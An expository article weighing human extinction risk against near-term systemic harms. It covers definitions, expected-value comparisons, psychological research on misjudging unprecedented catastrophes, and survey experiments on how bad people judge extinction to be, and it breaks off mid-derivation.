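# Are extinction risks underweighted compared with near-term systemic harms?

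## What is compared, and what underweighting means

Governments, charities and researchers have limited money and attention for preventing disasters, and they disagree about which to prevent first. Some researchers give priority to threats that could end the human species, such as an asteroid impact, an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence beyond human control. Others put at least equal weight on harms that spread through societies, economies and ecosystems, many of them already under way. Academic work on human extinction has grown quickly over the last two decades, and so has criticism of it. Policy Horizons Canada's *Global existential risks* (2023), a briefing from the Canadian government's foresight centre, reduces the debate to the question of how governments should use limited attention and money when threats differ in likelihood, and some are here now while others may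 lie in the distant future.

People who call extinction risk underweighted think it should get more weight than it does. Testing that claim requires knowing what counts as extinction risk, what it is being compared with, and by what measure it gets too little weight.

### Four terms

Extinction risk is the probability that the human species dies out within a stated period. The period matters because a 1 in 1,000 chance per century is small, but the same chance per year adds up to nearly 10% over a century. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A standard example of a possible cause is an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago and is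 the leading suspected cause of the mass extinction of that time. Specialists disagree about whether even an impact of that size would end the species, and some think that pockets of humanity would survive.

The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. A collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovered would qualify, even if millions of people were still alive. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) points out that a disaster does not count if humanity recovers from it, even after many millennia. The definition also requires a judgement about what makes a future worth having, and *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on worst-case climate change, calls it deeply ambiguous for that reason. *Systemic contributions to global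 catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term altogether.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that leaves survivors who may recover. Some writers use the phrase more broadly, with extinction as the worst case. The usual example is large-scale nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, as smoke from burning cities dims the sun and crops fail. Another team predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it unlikely that such a war would cause extinction directly.

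Researchers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe. One early proposal was 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of roughly a tenth of humanity, Kemp and colleagues use a quarter, and Shulman and Thornley use 5 billion deaths. Excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic came to about 15 million in 2020 and 2021, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *For the Good of the Globe*. The pandemic was therefore a global catastrophe by the 10-million threshold, but reaching a tenth of humanity would require more than fifty times as many deaths. A forecast of "global catastrophe" is hard to interpret unless it states the threshold.

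Systemic harm is loss spread through connected social, economic or ecological systems, with no single event as its cause. Kemp and colleagues give the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example of failures that reinforced one another across countries. Many of these authors use the slightly different term *systemic risk*, which means the potential for individual failures to cascade through a whole system. A society can suffer a systemic harm, such as steady soil degradation, for decades without any cascade.

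The terms overlap because "extinction" and "global catastrophe" describe how bad an outcome is, while "systemic" describes how it comes about. A systemic harm could therefore, in principle, end in extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a catastrophe that cut off power and food would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and how a world weakened by nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. *Global systemic risk*, a research page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, adds that slow stresses can reduce the world's resilience before any shock arrives. ÓhÉigeartaigh still regards total extinction as a very high bar, even for several threats combined. Even so, adding up extinction risks and systemic harms separately will count some threats twice.

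### What "underweighted" can mean

Underweighting a risk means giving it less concern, value or money than it should have by some stated standard. People use the term for four different complaints, and each needs its own standard.

People might underweight extinction risk by judging its probability too low. The standard for comparison is the best available estimate, which is a long-run frequency where one exists and expert judgement where none does. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction within a hundred years, while a smaller Chinese sample gave 15%. In a separate survey, 80 experts on extinction risk gave a median of 6% for this century. By that standard, the public does not underestimate the risk. The expert estimate is itself uncertain, though,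 because experts have no comparable extinction to learn from and rely heavily on subjective judgement.

People might instead give the loss too little value. Whether they do depends on the moral theory used to judge them, and moral theories disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes a view on which extinction is bad mainly because everyone alive would die, which makes it not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, a disaster that kills 99% of them kills about 8.1 billion, and extinction kills 82 million more. For someone who also counts the people who would have lived later, the deaths of that last 1% may matter more than all the other deaths. Someone who counts only the living has made no error of fact, so anyone who says they undervalue extinction is saying that their ethics is mistaken.

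Attention is a separate matter. Coleman and colleagues had 251 Americans rank eight issues by importance, and extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. Whether sixth is too low depends on the standard. If the standard is expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by the loss it would cause), then a 5% chance of losing 8.2 billion people comes to 410 million lives, and sixth looks very low. If the standard is how much good anyone could do by attending to the problem, the ranking might be reasonable, depending on whether attention would lower the risk.

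The last complaint is about money, and it is usually judged by cost-benefit analysis, under which a government should pay for a measure when its benefits exceed its cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this standard while counting only people alive today. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from artificial intelligence, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Assuming that the three are independent, they get a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on reducing these risks.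 Their argument depends on Ord's estimates being roughly right, and it covers disasters that kill most people, not only those that kill everyone.

Evidence for one of these complaints is not evidence for the others. Coleman's American respondents roughly matched the experts on probability and ranked extinction sixth of eight. They also thought that the world spends 2% of its income on preventing extinction and that it should spend 11%. World income exceeds $100 trillion a year, so even 2% would be more than $2 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with the "relatively small resources" that *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes. A government could fear extinction intensely and still be right to spend little on preventing it, if no spending would reduce the danger. Showing that people neglect rare events does not show that budgets are too small. A shortfall for extinction also does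 not imply a surplus for systemic harms, since both could be getting too little.

### The value of acting

Most of the quantitative arguments on this subject use some version of one formula:

$$\text{value of acting} = \frac{\text{cut in probability} \times \text{loss averted}}{\text{cost}}$$

For a harm that goes on for years, the loss is roughly the damage per year (magnitude) multiplied by the number of years it lasts (persistence). *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* also treats duration as a separate dimension of a disaster, alongside the number of people affected and the intensity of their suffering.

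The value of acting on a risk depends on how much the action changes its probability, so a large risk that nobody can reduce contributes nothing to that value. The reduction also can't be larger than the risk itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the probability of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. A programme that removed every natural extinction risk for a hundred years could therefore cut the probability of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points at most. A larger cut would have to come from reducing threats that humans create.

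*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* contains a worked version of the formula. It divides $250 billion of spending by the years of life saved, which are the expected number of events in a century times the loss per event times the fraction of the risk that the spending would remove. For biological disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, with one expected per century and a fifth of the risk removed, saving a year of life costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million. For existential risk the assumed reduction is only 1%, yet under one model a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5, because the loss is $10^{16}$ years of life, nearly all of which belong to future generations. Counting only today's 8.2 billion people, at 50 years each, raises the cost to roughly $3,000 to $122,000. That is still cheaper than preventing the smaller disasters, but the gap is far narrower.

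The comparison can be close, as in this simpler, invented example that counts only people alive today. One programme cuts the chance of extinction in the near future by 0.1 percentage points. The other ends a harm that would otherwise be certain to kill a million people a year for the next ten years.

| | Cutting extinction risk | Ending the ongoing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in probability | 0.001 | 1 (from certain to zero) |
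| Loss averted | 8.2 billion lives | 1 million a year × 10 years = 10 million lives |
| Expected lives saved | about 8 million | 10 million |

Reducing extinction risk does not automatically outweigh reducing near-term systemic harms. The two would be equal if the probability of extinction fell by about 0.12 percentage points, and no one can measure that probability so finely. With the totals this close, the choice depends on persistence, evidence and cost.

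If the harm lasted fifty years instead of ten, ending it would save 50 million lives, and the extinction programme would need to cut extinction risk by about 0.6 percentage points to match it. Some of those 50 million are not yet born, so a strict count of present lives would be lower. A catastrophe late in the century would also kill fewer of the people alive now, because many will have died of other causes by then. If future people count too, the comparison can favour reducing extinction risk, because extinction is permanent. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, trace this argument to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

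The evidence is much better for the ongoing harm. Officials can count a million deaths a year and check whether the number falls, but nobody can observe a 0.1-percentage-point fall in the chance of extinction. If the extinction programme cut the risk by a tenth of what its planners believed, it would save 0.8 million expected lives, and if it cut the risk by ten times what they believed, it would save 82 million. Poor evidence widens the range of possible benefits in both directions, and people disagree about how far a cautious decision-maker should mark down the uncertain programme.

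Cost can outweigh either consideration. If ending the harm cost ten times as much as cutting the extinction risk, the extinction programme would save about eight times as many lives per dollar. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) roughly estimated that reducing existential risk costs about $10,000 per year of life saved, counting only existing people. Lewis concluded that this is a good buy on those terms, though a worse one than the best global health programmes.

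### The two positions

People who would give systemic harms at least equal weight argue that these harms are already killing and impoverishing people, that their size can be measured, and that a government can tell whether its remedies work. The critics whom Policy Horizons Canada describes consider most of the familiar extinction scenarios improbable or remote, and the probabilities attached to those scenarios are largely guesswork. A focus on hypothetical future lives can also draw attention away from catastrophes that existing peoples, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples, are living through. The systemic view also takes the worst outcomes into account. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise inside the global system, so a society that repairs its institutions, food supply and ecosystems is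 also protecting itself against disasters that nobody has foreseen. Letting them decay may leave it without the means to respond to a larger threat.

Those who would give extinction more weight argue that it differs from every other loss because nobody survives to recover, learn from the mistake or compensate the victims. Even a small probability of losing everyone amounts to millions of expected deaths among people now alive, and Shulman and Thornley's case for more spending does not depend on counting future generations. If the people who would have lived later also count, the loss is larger still. Those who hold this view take no comfort from the lack of a track record, because humanity could not have observed its own extinction and because the technologies that worry experts most are new or do not yet exist. Floods and financial crashes leave victims who demand that they not happen again,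 but human extinction has no precedent to remember, and several known biases would lead people to neglect an event of that kind.

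## Do people misjudge events that have never happened?

The best-known argument that people misjudge events that have never happened comes from *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He reviewed decades of experiments on errors of judgement and asked how each error might distort people's thinking about catastrophe. He suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

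In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, extends the argument to law and politics. In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it, but societies can learn from experience to cooperate. Wiener argues that rare catastrophes provide no such experience. He attributes their neglect to an "unavailability heuristic", to "mass numbing" when there are very many victims, and to "underdeterrence", the weakness of any threat to punish those responsible.

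If people systematically neglect extinction risk, they should mostly err by worrying too little. Random mistakes would leave some people too worried and others not worried enough.

### Availability and causes of death

The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, since common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency affects recall. For example, most people think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter.

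Yudkowsky's main evidence that this affects judgements of danger is an American experiment reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers arranged 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and by how much.

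The students got some comparisons badly wrong. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and their average estimate was that accidents were 25 times as deadly. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but only 42% chose asthma. Overall they did better than these examples suggest, and usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. In another experiment, 74 people estimated how many people each cause killed. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

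Nothing on the list resembled extinction, because the researchers chose causes of death that had yearly statistics. The closest was smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. Yet 74% of the students thought it was a more likely cause of death than the smallpox vaccine, which did cause a few deaths. Smallpox had been notorious for killing people, so it was easy to recall, which isn't true of extinction. Still, most of the students clearly didn't treat a danger as impossible just because nobody was dying of it.

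The main result also creates a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Extinction is rarer than anything that kills Americans every year, so if people overestimate rare causes of death, they might overestimate extinction too. He bases the opposite prediction on evidence about floods. Many people refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and the geographer Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to prepare for losses no greater than those from the largest flood they remembered. Other geographers reported that dams make floods less frequent but encourage people to take fewer precautions, so average yearly damage rises.

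The flood evidence is a closer parallel to extinction than the list of deaths, because it concerns a disaster larger than any that people remember. But the residents had seen smaller floods, and the evidence comes from field studies, in which people may have had other reasons for what they did. For example, someone who could imagine a larger flood might still turn down insurance because they didn't know it was subsidised.

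Yudkowsky's essay *Availability* makes a stronger version of the claim, that people give events that have never happened a probability of zero. Coleman and colleagues reported that Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction within a century was 5%, which contradicts that version. A weaker version could still be true, because people might give a sensible number when asked in a survey but otherwise never think about extinction.

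The 1978 findings have also held up less well than their fame suggests. Textbooks cite them as proof that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as homicides, because newspapers report them so often. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested this claim on the original data and on two later datasets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, favoured an extra overestimation of dramatic deaths by about 8 in the original data, but favoured no such effect by nearly 5 in each later dataset. News coverage exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles more closely than those in the news.

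Pachur studied familiar diseases and accidents, not unprecedented events. His result could even support Yudkowsky's argument, since people who judge risks by deaths among their acquaintances might neglect human extinction, which has killed nobody they know. But this is an extrapolation to a completely different kind of event.

### Insensitivity to the number of victims

Wiener's "mass numbing" is an example of scope insensitivity, in which people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims. In a 1993 experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

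People also respond weakly to differences in the number of human deaths. Yudkowsky cites a 1995 study in which Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell varied the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water between 0.004 and 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The risk rose by a factor of about 600, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another experiment, varying the number of lives saved by a factor of ten had no effect.

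Some researchers think people value lives on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in deaths adds about the same amount of concern. In the drinking-water figures, a tenfold increase adds about $4 to what people would pay to avoid the deaths. If this pattern held up to 1,000 deaths per 1,000 people, they would pay about $26 to avoid everyone dying, and only two cents less to avoid 99% dying. These amounts are not real forecasts, since the experiment tested nothing above 2.43 deaths per 1,000, but they show how little a logarithmic scale distinguishes a large disaster from a total one.

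Psychologists disagree about why this happens. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single victim, such as a bird soaked in oil, and respond to that image and hardly at all to the number of victims. Others think people pay for the satisfaction of doing good, or name whatever they would give to "the environment" in general. If either of these other explanations is right, the answers don't measure how much people value birds or lives.

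There is also some evidence that people respond to proportions. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment was described as "saving 150 lives" and 13.6 when it was described as "saving 98% of 150 lives", even though that is fewer lives. Extinction is the one disaster that kills 100% of humanity, so people who think in proportions might give it extra weight.

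Scope insensitivity is better evidence of a consistent error than the list of deaths, because people in these experiments give too little weight to large numbers. But it concerns how bad people think a loss would be, not how likely they think it is. Someone who feels little difference between a thousand deaths and a million will also underestimate the harm from systemic problems such as air pollution or famine. The error is largest for extinction, where the numbers are largest, but correcting it would also raise concern about ongoing mass harms.

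### No chance to learn, and nobody to hold to account

Wiener argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from them, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. A government can ban a new chemical after the first cases of disease it causes, but it can't correct a policy that has led to human extinction. This would be true even if people made no errors of judgement.

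The closest experimental evidence is about feedback. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces, and had them give a range that they were 98% sure contained the answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range about 2% of the time, but it did so 43% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people their scores, explained the problem at length and gave them new questions. The share of answers outside the range fell from 34% to 19%, which was still far too high. Nobody can get this kind of feedback on their estimates of extinction risk.

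However, overconfidence makes people's estimated ranges too narrow at both ends, so it is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that extinction will happen or sure that it won't. Yudkowsky gives as an example his own earlier claim that there was a 90% chance of artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025. By 2008 he thought this claim was "complete gibberish".

People also learn less from experience than Wiener's contrast implies. In a 1995 experiment based on a real court case, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood at a drawbridge. Among those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions, but among those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight made no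 difference. People who see a past disaster as predictable tend to prepare for that disaster again and may still be unready for a new one.

Underdeterrence is a problem of incentives. Courts, voters and regulators deter recklessness by threatening to punish it afterwards, but the punishment they can impose is limited. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a disaster. Its expected liability is $10 million whether the damage would be $10 billion or $10 trillion, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If the disaster would kill everyone, its expected liability is zero, because no court would be left to collect.

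Fear of dying should make up for some of this. Yudkowsky remarks that even reckless scientists and corporations need a world in which to pursue their goals, so he expects anyone who destroys it to do so by mistake. Broad and Metz explain in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (*New York Times*, September 2026) that governments also hold back from using anthrax because they expect retaliation. But neither motive restrains people who don't believe their project is dangerous.

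People can be slow to act even when they may be in danger themselves. In a 1969 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In groups, people feel less responsible and take other people's calm as a sign of safety. The experiment involved a few strangers and an ambiguous danger, so its results may not apply to a government considering extinction. With systemic harms, a court may struggle to hold any one company responsible when thousands each add a little to the damage.

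### What a clean record proves

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years without dying out. This is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely than it seems, because of a selection effect: humans could only ever have observed a history in which they survived. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can dismiss extinction as unprecedented however high the true risk is, since nobody would be left to observe a precedent.

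For example, suppose that a civilisation has survived for three centuries, and that its extinction risk is either 10% or 50% per century. Its historians consider the two equally likely before they look at the record. The chance of surviving for three centuries is $0.9^3 = 73\%$ at the lower risk and $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ at the higher one. The historians would ordinarily treat survival as evidence and cut the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 15%. If the selection argument is right, they should leave it at 50%, because any historian who looks at the record will find no extinction in it, whichever risk is correct.

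The main objection is that survival is still evidence, even if nobody could have observed the alternative. Suppose someone fires a revolver at their own head twenty times, spinning the cylinder each time, without knowing whether it is loaded. They can only observe that they survived. But if they survive, they should conclude that the gun was probably empty, since with a single bullet in six chambers the chance of surviving is under 3%. Defenders of the selection argument reply that the player existed before the game began, whereas people alive today would never have been born if humanity had died out earlier. Philosophers still disagree about whether someone's own existence can count as evidence about the risks their ancestors faced.

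Some evidence largely avoids the problem. Survivors can count craters, study the extinction of other species and look for disasters that nearly killed everyone. Yudkowsky mentions the Toba eruption of about 75,000 years ago, which by one reading of the genetic evidence left only a few thousand people alive. Whether or not that reading is right, people can investigate such a disaster because some of those who lived through it had descendants.

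The selection effect matters most for natural risks, where the record is long. At an annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, the genus *Homo* would have had about a 10% chance of surviving the roughly two million years it has existed. If that survival counts fully as evidence, much higher natural risks are unlikely. Anyone who accepts the selection argument needs other grounds for that conclusion.

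For dangers that humans have created, the record is too short to estimate the risk well. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If the risk of extinction from them had been 0.1% a year, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving this long, and even at 1% a year the chance would have been 44%. Survival since 1945 can't rule out either figure, with or without a selection effect.

### Biases towards alarm

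Several other tendencies would lead people to worry too much about extinction. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. Flying, for example, seems more dangerous than driving, although it is safer. He said artificial intelligence causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. If he is right, people may fear a danger more because it is unprecedented, which is the reverse of what Yudkowsky predicts. But Hammitt was describing fear, and people can fear something without thinking it likely.

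The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described a related tendency, probability neglect. When people can vividly imagine a terrible outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They may react to a 1 in 1,000 chance much as they would to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Extinction by a hostile machine or an engineered virus is easy to imagine, partly because many films have shown it. A slow decline in soil quality is much harder to dread, so probability neglect could draw attention away from systemic harms.

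Detail also makes a story seem more likely, although each added detail can only make it less so. This error is the conjunction fallacy. In its most famous demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who had been active on social issues as a student. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

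$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group gave a significantly higher chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. This experiment is closer to judging extinction risk than most of those Yudkowsky cites, because the participants were professionals assessing an international crisis that hadn't happened. The result suggests that a detailed account of how artificial intelligence or a pandemic might kill everyone could persuade people more than it should.

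Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that it can also work in reverse, because a detailed reassurance is just as misleading. An example is the claim that nanotechnology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading and then build a defence. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9^7 = 52\%$. Because extinction could come from many causes, people might overestimate the risk of each scenario they hear about and still underestimate the total risk.

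In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, offers an explanation for both kinds of mistake. He argues that people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both awful and very unlikely. They focus on one and forget the other, and which one depends mostly on "outrage", his word for how much a danger upsets them. He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both are expected to kill 50 people a year, but he thinks the public would probably accept the first and certainly not the second.

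By that logic extinction should cause great outrage, since it is catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable. Sandman thinks that people ignore it anyway. Some find it too frightening to think about, while many believe that they can do nothing about it or that it isn't their responsibility. Others round a very small probability down to zero, or dislike the proposed precautions more than the danger. He bases this on four decades of advising companies and public agencies, and reports no experiment on extinction. Several of these reasons don't involve misjudging probability, and someone who ignores a danger because they really can't reduce it may be rational.

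Sandman was writing about an exaggeration by people who study catastrophes. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a group that wanted more work on global catastrophic risks, said the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. It took its extinction risk of 0.1% a year from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which had only assumed that figure for a model. The group published a correction after a critic pointed this out. There are no statistics for checking the probability of an event that has never happened, so people can easily mistake an assumption for an estimate.

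### Impatience without error

People could also neglect extinction without misjudging anything. The economists Growiec and Prettner describe a model in which the risk of extinction itself makes people less willing to invest in the future. If everyone may be dead before an investment pays off, it makes sense to spend the money now.

In each period of their model, every person has a chance $m$ of dying individually, and humanity has a chance $M$ of dying out. The discount factor is the weight that people give to a benefit one period later, compared with the same benefit today. For someone who cares only about themselves, it is the chance of surviving both dangers:

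$$(1-M)(1-m)$$

A family that cares equally about all its members can have children to replace those who die. With a birth rate of $b$, its discount factor is $(1-M)(1-m)(1+b)$. If births exactly balance individual deaths, $(1-m)(1+b) = 1$, and the discount factor is $1-M$, which depends only on the risk of extinction. Having children therefore offsets individual deaths but not extinction, which kills the children too. Even people who care as much about their descendants as about themselves become less patient when they think extinction is more likely.

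Suppose people believe the risk is 0.1% a year. A benefit 50 years away keeps $0.999^{50} = 95\%$ of its value. If they come to believe the risk is 1% a year, it keeps only 61%. The paper calls this a paradox because the greater the danger, the less people want to invest in the long-term projects that might reduce it. It makes an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, which they may still pay for.

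That exception is broad, because anyone who proposes a programme to prevent extinction presumably thinks it would work. Acknowledging the risk can also increase the incentive to act, since someone who believes the risk is zero has no reason to pay for prevention. The paradox is more convincing for investments with other aims, such as education or infrastructure, which lose value if nobody survives to use them.

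The effect is also small at the level of risk the public reports. A 5% chance of extinction per century reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by only about 2.5%. Growiec and Prettner note that economic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, which reduces the same benefit by more than 90%. If governments spend too little on the distant future, ordinary impatience could explain far more of the shortfall than fear of extinction. Impatience would also reduce spending to prevent slow systemic harms, such as the loss of fertile soil, whose worst effects lie decades away.

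### How far the experiments go

People misjudge the probability of unfamiliar risks, often by a lot, but these experiments show errors in both directions rather than a systematic bias in one. People may underestimate the chance of extinction because they have no memory of such an event, or overestimate it because they have heard a vivid story about one. None of the experiments measured which effect is stronger for extinction, so someone could argue for either conclusion by citing only the biases that support it.

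It is easier to defend the claim that people misjudge the size of the loss. In the experiments on birds and drinking water, people's concern grew far more slowly than the number of victims, and it would be surprising if that changed at 8 billion. Wiener's points about learning and punishment also suggest that people will do too little to prevent such events, but they describe people's circumstances rather than errors of judgment. They would give governments a reason to act early even if everyone's estimates were accurate.

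Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and said there should be. He also warned readers not to enjoy accusing others of bias, and advised them to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before explaining the mistake psychologically. For extinction, that means starting with evidence about asteroids, viruses or machines. Researchers have to ask people directly about extinction to find out whether they undervalue it, and several have since done so.

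## Experiments on how bad people think extinction would be

The main experiments on this question are based on a comparison in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took it as obvious that each is worse than the one before, and asked whether the greater difference is between peace and 99% dead or between 99% dead and everyone dead. He said most people would choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

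Parfit's reason was the future that survivors could still have. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could carry on that history, but nearly all of it would be lost if everyone died. Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would regret the loss of all that future happiness. Others care little about that total but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret losing the greatest achievements in these areas, which probably lie ahead.

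Parfit did not explain why most people would disagree. In the conference talk *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) took him to mean that people would focus on the individuals who suffer and die, nearly all of whom would also die in the smaller war.

### The 2019 experiments

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They first checked whether people think extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 78% did, and the group felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

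The main experiments used a milder version of Parfit's comparison. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll of the smaller disaster from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more believable. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and everyone dying from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said which gap was greater "in terms of badness", the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between the last two.

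Each participant saw one of five versions. The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | What participants read | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of humanity | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | A catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of humanity unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
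| Reminder | The plain version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | The plain version, with a very long and happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

In the plain version, only about one person in five shared Parfit's view, as he had expected. To see whether sympathy for the victims explained this, the researchers also tested versions in which the victims were zebras, or in which people became sterile and nobody died. They expected people to dwell less on the immediate harm in these cases. Both changes raised the share who agreed with Parfit in Britain, but in the United States the increase for sterility was small enough to be due to chance.

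People given the reminder read that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, even after a disaster that killed most people, because the survivors might recover. The utopia version described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. In this version, humanity recovered fully from the 80% catastrophe and then enjoyed the same future, while extinction meant the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture.

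Another 196 participants, all Oxford students, saw only the plain and utopia versions, and the shares were 37% and 77%. The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, recruited mainly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their shares were 86% and 95%. This suggests that the answers reflect a real difference in values, though the 86% comes from only 28 people, many of whom had probably met Parfit's argument before.

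The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including a third of the students who saw the plain version. Some of them may have thought that surviving an 80% catastrophe would be worse than dying in a total one. Leaving them out does not explain the main result, because the share of all British participants still rises from 19% for the plain version to 39% with the reminder and 67% for the utopia. The British participants came from a paid survey website and only 35% were women, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole population.

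### What the choice between two gaps can measure

Someone can care a great deal about humanity's future and still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad. To see why, let $N$ be the number of people alive and let $V$ be how much someone values humanity's future, measured in present lives. Let $p$ be the chance that the survivors of an 80% catastrophe never recover, so that the future is lost anyway. The two gaps are then:

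$$\text{from no catastrophe to 80\% dead} = 0.8N + pV$$

$$\text{from 80\% dead to everyone dead} = 0.2N + (1-p)V$$

The gap between 80% and everyone is greater only if

$$(1-2p)V > 0.6N$$

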